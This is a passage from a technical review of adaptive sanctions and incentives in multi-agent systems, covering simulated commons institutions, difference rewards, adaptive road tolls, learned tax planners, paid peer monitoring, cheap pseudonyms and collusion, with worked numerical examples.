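The rules are written in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out how events change what is true, and they define who has the power to do what. A *head* opens a ballot, each member may vote once, and the head must declare the result that the voting rule produces. A *monitor* reports members who take more than their share. The head can then suspend the offender's right to request resources. Restoring this right does not reset the count of past offences, so the next sanction is more severe. The offender can appeal, and a successful appeal removes the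 offence from the count.

Pitt and colleagues tested these rules with 100 members and 20 outsiders who drew on a shared pool of up to 10,000 units. At full demand, the members would ask for about 4,500 units per time step. In lean periods, no more than 3,500 flowed back in, so the institution had to save or ration.

Members voted at every step on how to allocate the pool. When it was more than about three-quarters full, they preferred a queue, which gives members their full request in turn. Otherwise they preferred equal rations. In some tests, half the members took up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. The monitor checked a tenth of the members at each step. The first three offences led to suspensions of 5, 10 and 15 steps, and a fourth led to expulsion.

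The table shows the total agents took from the pool, in thousands of units, over a run of up to 500 steps. Each row adds one principle to those above it. The theoretical maximum was 2,002.

| Principle added | All members comply | Some overuse and accidental errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 597 | Not tested |
| Allocation rules | 780 | Not tested |
| Voting on allocation | 1,993 | 765 |
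| Monitoring, with expulsion for a first offence | Not in this test | 1,000 |
| Graduated sanctions | Not in this test | 1,537 |
| Appeals | Not in this test | 1,581 |

Voting brought a large improvement, but perhaps because it made decisions more frequent rather than because members took part in them. Without voting, an outside body chose the allocation method by the same reasoning, but only every 50 steps. An outside body that decided at every step might have done as well.

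Graduated sanctions helped partly because the alternative, expulsion for a first offence, was so harsh. It removed far more members than the 50 who deliberately overused the pool. Suppose members make accidental errors at random and half of these errors involve taking too much. A careful member would then have about a 71% chance of being caught at least once in 500 steps, but only about a 4% chance of being caught four times. Graduated sanctions also gave offenders a chance to reform, although this worked because the simulation allowed agents to become more compliant after a suspension.

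Pitt and colleagues' results complicate their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. In a separate test where every member complied, adding monitoring reduced the total from 1,987 to 405, and the pool ran out in every trial. Checking ten members at 50 units each used 500 units per step and prevented no violations. Checking only one member per step gave a total of 1,829. The right amount of monitoring depended on the population, and the institution had no way to discover it.

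The simulation also provides little evidence about adaptive sanctions set by vote. The formal rules let the institution change the number of offences before expulsion, but in the experiments members voted only on allocation, and the scale of sanctions stayed fixed.

### What members still have to agree on

To take part in this institution, a member needs to know how full the pool is and how much it wants to take. The monitor needs to know what each agent took, which the simulation supplies without error. Nobody needs the global utility function, and Pitt and colleagues use the total taken from the pool only to judge the results afterwards. That measure is easier to accept here than in an energy market because everyone wants the same resource. The total also appears to count what violators took as a benefit.

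Members have to agree on who belongs, who may vote and how to count the votes. In the simulation, they choose between only two allocation methods, so voting cycles cannot arise and nobody gains by voting insincerely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that with three or more options, any rule that accepts all preferences and always picks one winner sometimes rewards insincere voting, unless one person decides everything.

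The energy market could avoid this problem by voting on a single number, such as the permitted hours without power. Suppose each household wants a limit of 2 hours, the broker 12 and the factory 24. The middle choice is 2 hours if everyone has a vote, but 12 if the coalition counts as one voter. The members no longer have to agree on the value of a household's dollar, but the dispute over who gets a vote has much the same consequences.

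Ostrom dealt with this by distinguishing levels of rules. Everyday rules govern who takes what, while higher-level rules govern how members change the everyday rules and who may take part. The higher rules are harder to change, so members can argue about this month's allocation without reopening the question of who votes. But somebody has to settle that question first, and the households and the factory may find that hard because they already know which side they will be on.

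### Testing a particular system

The agency can test whether the disagreement over weights matters in a given system. It would estimate what each party gains or loses from an act, calculate the weight at which the sanction should change direction, and ask which weights the parties would defend.

Suppose everyone in the energy market would count a household's dollar as worth between one and three factory dollars. If the factory gained $400 from the diversion, any weight below about 3.6 would support a lower fine, so everyone would favor one. If it gained $60, any weight above 0.75 would support a higher fine, so everyone would favor that instead. In either case, the parties would share a measure good enough for this decision, even though they disagreed about the exact weights.

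With the original gain of $150, the answer changes at 1.5, well inside the disputed range. The agency would then have to find out whether the parties accept compensation, a limit on interruptions or a vote, any of which would let it set sanctions without a common measure of gain. If they reject all three, the objection holds for that market, because any sanction would impose one side's weights on the other.

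## Can gains be measured or learned while the system runs?

Even if the parties in the energy market agree on a goal, such as fewer hours without promised power, the regulatory agency still has to find out whether raising the broker's fine helps achieve it. According to Nardin and colleagues, an adaptive scheme requires advance knowledge of whether the system is gaining or losing. The agency could instead start without this knowledge and learn from a performance reading, which shows how well the market is doing but not why.

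### Finding a better fine by trial and error

The simplest method has three steps, which the agency repeats for as long as the market runs:

1. It keeps the current fine for a while and records the average reading.
2. It changes the fine slightly and records the average again.
3. It keeps whichever fine did better, then tries another small change in the direction that helped.

This requires no global utility function and no model of the agents, but it can take a long time. Suppose a higher fine would raise the reading by 2 units per step, while the weather and other chance events make the reading vary with a standard deviation of 20. If the agency observes n steps at each fine, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

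√(2 × 20²/n).

With 800 steps at each fine, the standard error is 1, which is half the true gain. The table shows how often the agency would pick the worse fine, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and the steps are independent.

| Steps at each fine | Standard error | Chance of picking the worse fine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 42% |
| 50 | 4 | 31% |
| 200 | 2 | 16% |
| 800 | 1 | 2% |

Comparing two fines for 800 steps each takes 1,600 steps. On a road with a reading every minute, this would take just over a day, but the solar coalition, with one payment a month, would need 133 years. Cautious changes take even longer to evaluate. If halving the change in the fine also halves the gain, the agency needs four times as many steps.

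Some small changes to a sanction have no effect. When servicing costs Mary $30, only a fine above $12.50 makes it worthwhile. An institution that compared fines of $5 and $6 would find no difference, because she would skip the servicing under both. It would have to try a much larger change to discover that fines work.

### Drift and delay

A long comparison is also valid only if nothing except the fine changes. Suppose the reading rises by 0.005 units per step because households gradually buy better panels. If the agency tries the old fine for 800 steps and then the higher one for 800, the trend alone raises the second average by 4 units. A higher fine that actually left the market 2 units per step worse off would appear to leave it 2 units better off.

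Switching between the fines more often reduces this error, and applying them in the order high, low, low, high cancels a steady trend. But agents need time to respond to a new fine. If they take 100 steps to adjust, an agency that switches every 50 steps mostly measures behaviour left over from the previous fine. Each trial should therefore be long enough for agents to adjust but short enough that the population changes little in the meantime, and no length works well if the population changes as quickly as the agents adjust.

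Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, measured the effect of delay in a simulated economy. One language model sets income taxes for 100 others that act as workers and decide how long to work. The tax-setting model, or planner, can change the rates once per "tax year", whose length the researchers varied:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Share of the best attainable welfare |
|---|---|---|
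| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to adjust fully, so readings from shorter tax years were misleading. The planner's poor results with short years were probably not due to having too few chances to change the taxes, since it had about 39 tax years when each lasted 8 steps and 47 when each lasted 128.

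One remedy is to wait for agents to adjust, and another is to reward the planner for results over several periods. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026), which tests language models as policy-makers in macroeconomic simulators, hypothesizes that such rewards rank policies better than single-step rewards.

### Whose act made the difference

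A system total combines the effects of everyone's behaviour, so it is hard to measure one member's change from the total alone. Suppose 100 households supply power, and each one's deliveries vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 units per step. The total then has a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example. If one household starts delivering an average of 2 more units per step, an institution that sees only the total needs 800 steps before the change and 800 after it to estimate the increase with a standard error of 1. If the institution could subtract the other 99 households' deliveries, it would need only 8 steps before and 8 after.

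Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, propose a reward that makes this kind of subtraction. They call it the "wonderful life utility", and it is a type of difference reward:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the global utility function, z is the state of the system, and z₋ᵢ is the same state with agent i's part set to zero. If agent i's action also affects what other agents do later, the calculation has to set those effects to zero too. What remains in z₋ᵢ does not depend on the agent's action. Any change in its action therefore changes Dᵢ and G by exactly the same amount, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the system's utility.

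Rewarding every agent with the full value of G would also align their interests, but each agent would have trouble detecting its own effect on G. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* says that difference rewards have a better signal-to-noise ratio. It adds that a reward generally cannot be both perfectly aligned with the system's utility and independent of what other agents do.

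One of Wolpert and Tumer's examples is Braess' paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey worse. Six travellers divide equally between two main routes connecting two towns, and each has a delay of 83. A new road then creates a shortcut through the parts of both routes that congest most easily. Two travellers now take each main route and two take the shortcut, and everyone's delay rises to 92. Nobody can do better by switching alone.

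Difference rewards would solve the problem. If one traveller leaves the shortcut for a main route, its own cost rises from 92 to 93, but the total cost falls from 552 to 524. Without this traveller, the total would be 399, so its cost under the difference reward falls from 153 to 125, which gives it a reason to switch. If the other shortcut traveller then moves to the other main route, everyone's cost returns to 83.

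In simulated data networks, Wolpert and Tumer found that shortest-path routers had costs up to 32% higher per packet than routers using approximate difference rewards. This was even though the shortest-path routers had exact information about current loads, while the others had to estimate their costs.

An institution needs the global utility function and the state of the system to calculate these rewards, but it does not need to predict how the system would have developed without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer could program their routers to pursue the reward, whereas uncontrolled agents already have their own goals, so the institution would have to charge them for the harm they do to others. On the road network, this charge is 61 for a traveller on the shortcut, because the traveller already bears 92 of the 153. If the traveller switched routes, the charge would fall to 32.

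### Tolls based on current delays

A marginal-cost charge equals the extra harm an action does to others. Setting a road toll this way involves the same learning problem as setting a fine, although the toll is not a sanction, because driving on a busy road does not violate a norm.

*Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) illustrates such tolls with a highway that always takes one hour and a shortcut whose travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the shortcut because it is never slower, and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. A toll on the shortcut worth half an hour of a driver's time produces this even split.

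Calculating exact marginal-cost tolls requires knowing how much each driver will delay all the others, which depends on future traffic and on what would have happened without that driver. Sharon and colleagues propose a simpler rule, Δ-tolling, that each road can apply separately:

toll = β(t − T),

where t is the road's current travel time, T is its travel time without traffic, and β is a constant that the designer has to tune. The result is in units of time, which the designer converts to money using an estimate of what drivers would pay on average to save time. If a 10-minute road currently takes 12 minutes and β is 4, the toll is worth 8 minutes.

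They prove that this rule gives the marginal-cost toll if travel time follows a standard formula,

t = T + a·vᵝ,

where v is the volume of traffic and a is a constant for the road. One more driver slows each of the v drivers by a·β·vᵝ⁻¹. The total harm is therefore a·β·vᵝ, which equals β(t − T). The road's operator can set this toll without measuring the volume of traffic or knowing where anyone is going.

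Delay causes problems for this rule as well. If drivers choose a route using the latest toll but enter the road one step later, they may all take the shortcut while its toll is zero, then all avoid it once the toll has risen. Sharon and colleagues prevent this by changing the toll gradually:

new toll = R·β(t − T) + (1 − R)·old toll.

In detailed traffic simulations, an R of about 0.0001 worked best. At that rate, the toll takes about 6,900 updates to move halfway to a new level.

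The table shows average travel times with the best value of β for two road networks. The simple model calculates delays from traffic volumes, while the detailed one also simulates queues that block other roads.

| Network and model | No tolls | Best tolls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, simple | 20.74 minutes | 19.95 minutes | 4% |
| Sioux Falls, detailed | 24.74 minutes | 19.92 minutes | 19% |
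| Downtown Austin, simple | 21.92 minutes | 21.78 minutes | 1% |
| Downtown Austin, detailed | 20.67 minutes | 15.64 minutes | 24% |

Sharon and colleagues give the reductions in the detailed model as 24% and 32%, but those figures appear to be how much longer journeys took without tolls than with them. They also report increases in social welfare of 26% and 33%, assuming drivers get the toll money back, for example through lower taxes. They did not test the tolls on real roads, which they considered infeasible at the time for technological and regulatory reasons.

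In *Network-wide adaptive tolling for connected and automated vehicles*, Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017) say they gave up provable optimality so that their tolling rule would work with many traffic models. They also cite studies in which marginal-cost tolls made traffic worse because demand or road capacity was uncertain. Other researchers use trial-and-error tolls, which an operator changes from day to day according to observed traffic volumes. These tolls can provably reach the optimum even if the operator does not know the demand or how delays depend on traffic.

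*Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) studies tolls on parallel roads where travellers arrive and leave at random. It shows that the tolls eventually stay close to the optimum if they change more slowly than the traffic does. This result covers random turnover around a fixed optimum, but not a lasting change in the population that moves the optimum.

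### Charges for agents that are still learning

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, extend marginal-cost charges to many other kinds of interaction. The operator charges agent i an amount pᵢ for each unit of its action xᵢ and updates the charge as follows:

new pᵢ = (1 − s)·old pᵢ + s·eᵢ, where eᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ.

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of the update, Φ is the cost to society, and ℓᵢ is the agent's own cost before the charge. The difference eᵢ is the agent's externality, or how much a small increase in its action costs others.

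Suppose a household draws 10 kWh from the grid at the busiest hour when there is no charge. Drawing x kWh instead costs it (10 − x)²/2 cents in inconvenience. The strain on the grid costs everyone else x²/2 cents, so the household's externality is x cents per kWh. If s is 0.1, the first update sets the charge at 1 cent per kWh, and the household reduces its use to 9 kWh. The next update raises the charge to 1.8 cents, and use falls to 8.2 kWh. The charge approaches 5 cents per kWh and use approaches 5 kWh, which minimises the total cost.

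In this example, the operator never has to learn how much the household dislikes using less power. That inconvenience is part of both Φ and ℓ, and it cancels out because Φ is an unweighted sum of everyone's costs. If the operator counted the household's inconvenience twice in Φ, one copy would remain in the formula, and the operator would have to estimate it. The operator could infer it from the current charge, but only after the household had fully adjusted.

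Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if the charges stop changing, they minimise social cost, provided that each set of charges has a unique equilibrium and the social cost function has a suitable shape. The charges are guaranteed to stop changing only under further conditions, including that agents settle under any fixed charge and that the charges change more slowly than the agents' behaviour. However, the operator does not need to know which learning method the agents use.

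The externality formula differs from the common approach of changing the charge in whichever direction lowers the total cost. In an example with two roads, almost none of the charges at which that approach can stop produce the best outcome. The formula avoids this problem because it shows that an action harms others even when a small change in the charge would not affect anyone's behaviour.

### Time or knowledge

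The methods differ in what they use in place of advance knowledge of gains and losses:

| Method | What the institution observes | What the designer has to supply | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | A performance reading | A goal that the reading measures | It can be very slow, and drift or delay can mislead it |
| Difference rewards | The state of the system | The global utility function | Proof that rewards match the system's utility; lower costs in simulated data networks |
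| Δ-tolling | Current travel time on each road | Travel time without traffic, β and an average value of time | Proof for one delay formula; shorter journeys in traffic simulations |
| Externality-based charges | Agents' current actions | Marginal effects on social cost and on each agent's own cost | Proof that the final charges are optimal; convergence under certain conditions |

None of these methods requires knowing beforehand whether the system will gain or lose, so this part of the objection is not true in general. But the last three methods save time by using knowledge of how one agent's action affects others. The ring road's institution learned these effects with its Bayesian network. A sponsor that steers agents towards an outcome fixed in advance may not need to measure the system's gains at all.

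The solar coalition has this knowledge because the broker's contract specifies the income from every possible set of deliveries. If all three households deliver 350 kWh, they can calculate from the contract alone that Mary's share adds $38.50 to the total, without waiting 133 years to find out. The wider energy market has no such formula for the harm a power cut does to a family.

### Planners trained in simulated economies

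A simulator can provide the many trials that a real system cannot. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used one to train an artificial planner that sets income taxes. Taxes are not sanctions, but the planner has to learn how agents it does not control respond to a financial incentive.

In the main simulation, four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. They differ in how much they earn from building. Each agent learns to maximise a utility that rises with money and falls with work. The planner can see trades but not the agents' skills. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets a tax rate for each income bracket. The system divides the revenue equally among the agents.

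The planner's reward is based on one of two measures of welfare. The first is an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to agents with lower incomes. The second is equality multiplied by productivity. The simulator calculates both exactly.

Training the planner and the agents together is unstable, because each keeps changing the conditions under which the other learns. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced the disutility of work and then taxes. They also trained the agents on random tax rates first, so that the agents could respond sensibly to many tax systems before the planner began to optimise.

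They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the main simulation, it did better:

| Measure of welfare | Gain over the Saez tax, four agents | Gain over the Saez tax, ten agents |
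|---|---|---|
| Weighted average utility | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The planner did this even though high earners learned to reduce their taxes by shifting income between years. It could also account for indirect effects that the formula leaves out. For example, a higher rate on large incomes led the best builder to buy fewer materials, which lowered the incomes of agents who earned too little to be taxed at that rate.

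This interaction also made it difficult to estimate the right taxes from data. A typical statistical analysis put the responsiveness of income to taxes at about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with an assumed value of about 3. An institution that used the measured value would have set the wrong taxes.

Training used a billion samples, or ten million tax years if each sample was one step of the simulation. Governments cannot experiment on this scale, and Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

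The welfare measure also affected which taxes looked best. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal tax on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the planner's success also depends on the welfare measure, and on agents having no responses outside those in the model. For example, the agents could gather, trade and build, but could not hide their income.

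### Language models as taxpayers

Later planners use richer models of the agents they govern. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) gives the planner a learned model of the agents to help it set taxes without seeing their skills. With four agents, the planner achieved a higher product of equality and productivity, again measured in the simulator, than two standard learning methods.

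The 100 workers in *LLM Economist* are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model. Each has a different occupation and outlook, with skills based on US census data. The planner, also a language model, receives a record of past taxes and the welfare they produced, proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points in each bracket, and observes the result. This is essentially the trial-and-error method from the beginning of this section, with a language model choosing what to try.

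The planner has instructions to try new taxes and to return to those that worked. As a percentage of the best attainable level, welfare fell by 7 points when the first instruction was removed and by almost 22 points when the second was removed. A planner that explores without settling on good taxes therefore fails to use much of what it learns.

In a test with seven tax brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates. Searching near the planner's solution produced a schedule that raised it by 114%. In a three-bracket test, a version of the Saez tax also did better than the planner, although the paper's abstract claims that the planner improves on Saez solutions. Both of the better schedules started from the planner's solution, which suggests that the planner is good at finding a promising range of taxes but not at finding the best taxes within it.

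Karten and colleagues also had the workers elect a planner each tax year to set the taxes. Voting did not ensure that the planner served everyone. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept their utilities at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower.

In the seven-bracket test, each worker's utility also depended on whether the language model reported satisfaction with its taxes. The simulated workers were not trying to influence the planner, so it could treat their answers as honest. Real taxpayers who knew that complaints would lower their taxes would have a reason to complain, so this measure of performance would become less reliable once the institution acted on it.

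### Planners that govern people

A few experiments have tested learned planners on people. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner in simulation to recommend which members of a group should interact. They then used it with 208 people in 13 groups who played a cooperation game for real money. By the end, the average cooperation rate was 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. The planner took a conciliatory approach to defectors, whereas earlier strategies had separated them from cooperators.

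*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which people receive resources and can either keep them or return them with interest. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained a planner on these imitations to maximise the players' total return. The planner promoted sustainable contributions from real participants.

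These experiments are evidence that what a planner learns in a simulator can carry over to people. They are weaker evidence that an institution can learn while it governs, because both planners learned beforehand. The games also recorded every choice and calculated every payoff, which made success easy to measure.

A research brief from METRANS, a transport research consortium, describes an experiment in which the operator did learn from people's responses. Participants chose routes on a computer screen while an algorithm changed each route's price in proportion to the number of users in the previous round. The algorithm used their choices to estimate how much they valued their time, and the researchers used this estimate to set marginal-cost prices. The researchers only had to infer this one value because they controlled the roads and could observe all the traffic.

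An institution can choose the wrong sanctions even with accurate measurements if it measures the wrong thing. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) argues that incentive designers should be judged on net social welfare as well as on the cooperation they produce. In the first wave of Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, for example, an institution that monitored only contributions would have kept punishment even though punishment left players worse off on average.

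## What happens when violations are hidden and violators can leave?

An institution can sanction only the violations it finds and the agents it can still reach. Most schemes described so far, including Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's fines, assume that neither limit matters.

### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a norm, the institution detects the violation with probability p, and the sanction costs the agent s. An agent that is indifferent to risk compares its gain with its average loss, so the sanction deters it only if

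p·s ≥ g, or s ≥ g/p.

If g is 10 and p is 0.2, the fine has to be at least 50. If the agent has left a deposit of 30 and can leave without paying more than that, its average loss is only 6, so it still gains 4 by violating the norm. A deposit of 30 would be enough only if the institution detected at least one violation in three.

This reasoning comes from the economics of crime, where *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as two things that public policy can change. Raising the punishment often looks cheaper than catching more violators, since a fine of 50 costs little more to collect than a fine of 10, while finding five times as many violations takes many more inspectors.

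But large fines also keep agents from signing contracts. In Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's model, a fine of 10 is enough if the institution detects every violation, and half of an evenly spread population would sign a contract with that fine. Only one agent in six would sign with a fine of 50.

Agents' ability to leave also limits how large a fine is useful. An agent will pay a fine only up to what it would lose by leaving, which includes its deposit, the cost of a new identity and the business its old reputation would have brought. If these add up to 30, a fine of 500 deters the agent no more than a fine of 30. An institution that raises its fine whenever violations exceed a target could keep raising it without affecting agents who plan to leave, while honest agents who intend to stay would face the full fine for an accident.

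### When concealment lowers the fine

Hidden violations also lead an institution to set fines too low if it adjusts them to the number of violations it detects. Suppose the institution has a target violation rate of 10% and detects one violation in five. If 40% of agents break the norm, it detects violations by only 8% of agents and lowers the fine. The fine keeps falling until more than 50% of agents break the norm.

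The formula that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira use would do even worse, because it tolerates a higher share of violations when few agents face an obligation. The table applies a detection rate of one in five to their formula, with 1,000 agents and a target of 10%:

| Agents who faced the obligation | Tolerated share of violations | Actual share at which the fine starts to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | Never |
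| 500 | 17% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 49% |

If all 100 agents in the first row broke the norm, the institution would find about 20 violations. It tolerates 24, so the fine would fall to zero.

An institution that knew its detection rate could correct the count by dividing 8% by 0.2. But it can't calculate that rate from its own records, which omit undetected violations, and agents can change the rate by hiding what they do. Suppose a company gains 10 from a violation that the institution normally detects 80% of the time. The company can spend 5 to hide the violation, which lowers the detection rate to 20%. With a fine of 8, an open violation costs the company 6.4 on average and a hidden one costs 6.6, so the company doesn't hide it. With a fine of 9, the costs are 7.2 and 6.8, so it does. Raising the fine from 8 to 9 would cut detected violations by three-quarters without preventing any. To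 deter the company, the fine would have to be at least 25.

Random inspections would give a better estimate of the violation rate than ordinary reports. If thorough inspections of 100 randomly chosen agents find 40 violations, the true rate is probably near 40%. But inspections can use a lot of resources. In the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, monitoring emptied the shared pool.

Measuring performance is another way to notice hidden violations. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira point out that the adaptive institution of Campos and colleagues does not assume that every violation is detected. Its assistants measure how quickly data spreads. Undetected violations that slow the sharing affect this measurement, but it doesn't show whom to sanction.

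### Paying agents to check each other

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to increase detection without relying on fines, which an institution may be unable to collect from agents who can leave and return under another name. Its example is a website with rules against content such as copyrighted images and defamatory comments. The agents check each other's posts before publication, and the site discards any bad post they find. Posting costs one token of scrip, a currency useful only within the system, and agents can earn tokens by monitoring.

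In the *inadvertent* setting, agents break the rules only by accident, with a known probability b. A monitor receives 1/b tokens if it finds a bad post and nothing otherwise. If b is 0.2, it receives five tokens one time in five, so it earns an average of one token per check, which is the price of a post. It must produce evidence of the violation, so it earns nothing by pretending to check. Agents volunteer to monitor whenever they have fewer than k tokens, and the system picks one volunteer at random.

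The number of tokens in circulation has to stay stable. With too few, agents often lack the tokens to post, and with too many, nobody needs to monitor. In Alechina and colleagues' scheme, the poster therefore gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the monitor.

They prove that if the agents are patient and numerous enough, there is a value of k at which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its own strategy. The agents then check every post and catch every violation. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody monitors, so the site has to announce the strategy it wants and ask agents to follow it.

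In simulations with 1,000 agents, an average of two tokens each, k = 5 and b = 0.2, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the theoretical prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as big, which Alechina and colleagues consider possibly still tolerable. When every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the distribution came close to the prediction within about five rounds per agent. Taking one token from each of five agents to pay a monitor, instead of five from one agent, spared agents sudden losses but left more of them without tokens.

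The simulated agents were programmed to follow the monitoring strategy. The results therefore support the design of the currency, but only the proof supports the claim that self-interested agents would choose to monitor.

### Deliberate violations

In the *strategic* setting, where agents choose whether to break the rules, perfect enforcement is impossible. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Monitors would then earn nothing and stop checking, which would make bad posts worthwhile again.

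Alechina and colleagues therefore accept a small rate of violations. A good post is worth 1 to the agent, and a bad post is worth κ > 1 if it appears. The system has each submitted post checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 2, monitors check half the posts, so a bad post is worth an average of 1, the same as a good one. This is the deterrence condition with a fixed sanction. An agent gains 1 by submitting a bad post instead of a good one, but loses the 2 the bad post would have been worth if a monitor finds it, so the detection rate has to be one-half.

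At that rate, agents have no reason to prefer good posts or bad ones. To keep bad posts at a target share β\*, the system changes the probability of a check to

1 − β\*/(βκ),

where β is the share of bad posts it has observed. With κ = 2 and a target of 5%, it checks half the posts when 5% are bad, 75% when 10% are bad, and 37.5% when 4% are bad. The scheme thus adapts the probability of a sanction rather than its size.

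The system has to calculate β from the checked posts alone. These are a fair sample because the system selects them at random after agents submit them. If 10% of posts are bad and monitors check half of all posts, the violations they find amount to only 5% of all posts. A system that used this figure would wrongly conclude that it had met its target.

The designer also has to estimate κ. If the estimate is 2 but the true value is 4, monitors have to check 75% of posts to remove the advantage of a bad one, and the formula sets a rate that high only when 10% of posts are bad. Ignoring any effect on the monitors' pay, the system would settle at 10% bad posts, twice its target.

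This mechanism does not require a global utility function, although Alechina and colleagues add up gains and losses to work out when monitoring is worthwhile. For example, if 20% of posts are bad by accident and a check lowers a monitor's utility by 0.1, monitoring increases total welfare only if a bad post does more than 1.5 units of harm. The mechanism covers only norms that forbid a single action, so it could check a post but not a promise to deliver power throughout a month.

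### Leaving and coming back

New agents start without tokens in this system. Otherwise, an agent could spend its starting tokens, leave without having monitored anything, and return under a new name to collect more. A newcomer can earn tokens by monitoring or wait to receive one at random, so taking a new identity delays an agent's next post. When an agent leaves, the others remove it from their lists. If the population changes a lot, the system multiplies every agent's tokens by the same factor to restore the average.

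*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this kind of burden on newcomers is hard to avoid. In its model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 2. Everyone can look up what each name has done. If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round.

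If players can freely take new names, a player can defect, gain 1 and return as an apparent newcomer. To prevent this, established players can sometimes defect against newcomers, including genuine ones, since they can't tell them apart from returning offenders. If a tenth of a large population leaves and is replaced each round, established players have to do this about 58% of the time, and average payoffs fall by about 5%. If a fifth leaves, payoffs fall by about 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

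Discarding a bad reputation by taking a new name is called whitewashing. In the reputation model in *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011), giving newcomers a better starting reputation raises welfare but also makes whitewashing more attractive. According to *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013), Feldman and colleagues found that a system should penalise newcomers only when turnover is high.

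An entry fee can replace the dues, but it can exclude poorer people. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. The fee would have to exceed 100 to stop a wealthy player from defecting to gain 1. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds earns only 10 from full cooperation, so they would not pay it. A refundable bond is easier on honest players, but it ties up their money, and somebody has to decide when a player forfeits it.

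Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity, then uses a cryptographic technique to certify the pseudonym without seeing it. Players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks a certificate. This restores full cooperation without dues or fees, but it depends on an intermediary that can recognise every person and refuses to issue a second certificate. Owners must wait a random time before using their pseudonyms, because otherwise the intermediary could guess who is behind them.

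### Collusion and false reports

A reward for finding violations gives agents a reason to stage them. One agent could submit a bad post so that a friend can find it and collect the tokens. Alechina and colleagues prevent this by choosing both the monitor and the agent who pays at random, so a group of any size is as likely to pay the reward as to receive it.

A monitor could also approve a friend's bad post. Suppose κ is 2, monitors check half the posts, and ten of 500 volunteers are friends of the poster. A friend would do only one check in 50, which raises the average value of a bad post from 1 to 1.02. But one owner might add 500 fake identities to 500 genuine volunteers. If the fakes always approved each other's posts, a bad post would be worth 1.5 on average, although a fake would forgo a token reward each time it approved one. Starting newcomers without tokens does not prevent this,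 because agents without tokens are always willing to monitor. A second random check would help but would require more monitoring.

The agents keep a public record of everyone's tokens, and the system stops if they disagree about the record, so one saboteur could shut the system down by lying. Alechina and colleagues suggest using established agreement protocols. These work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number of malicious agents if agents can sign their messages cryptographically.

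False accusations are not a problem in their model because anyone can verify the evidence almost instantly. That may be realistic for a copied image, but a buyer and a seller can disagree about whether a report was well written or a repair was adequate, and then they need an arbitrator. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a draft standard for software agents under which a client puts the payment for a task in escrow and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client. Escrow also reduces the problem of exit, because a provider that disappears before finishing the work does not get paid.

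A deposit can discourage false reports, but its size depends on how often the arbitrator is right. Suppose a successful report earns 20, and a reporter whose claim fails loses its deposit. The table shows the smallest deposit that makes false reports unprofitable, and what an honest reporter then earns on average:

| Arbitrator is right | Deposit needed | Average earnings from an honest report |
|---|---|---|
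| 80% of the time | 5 | 15 |
| 60% of the time | 13.3 | 6.7 |
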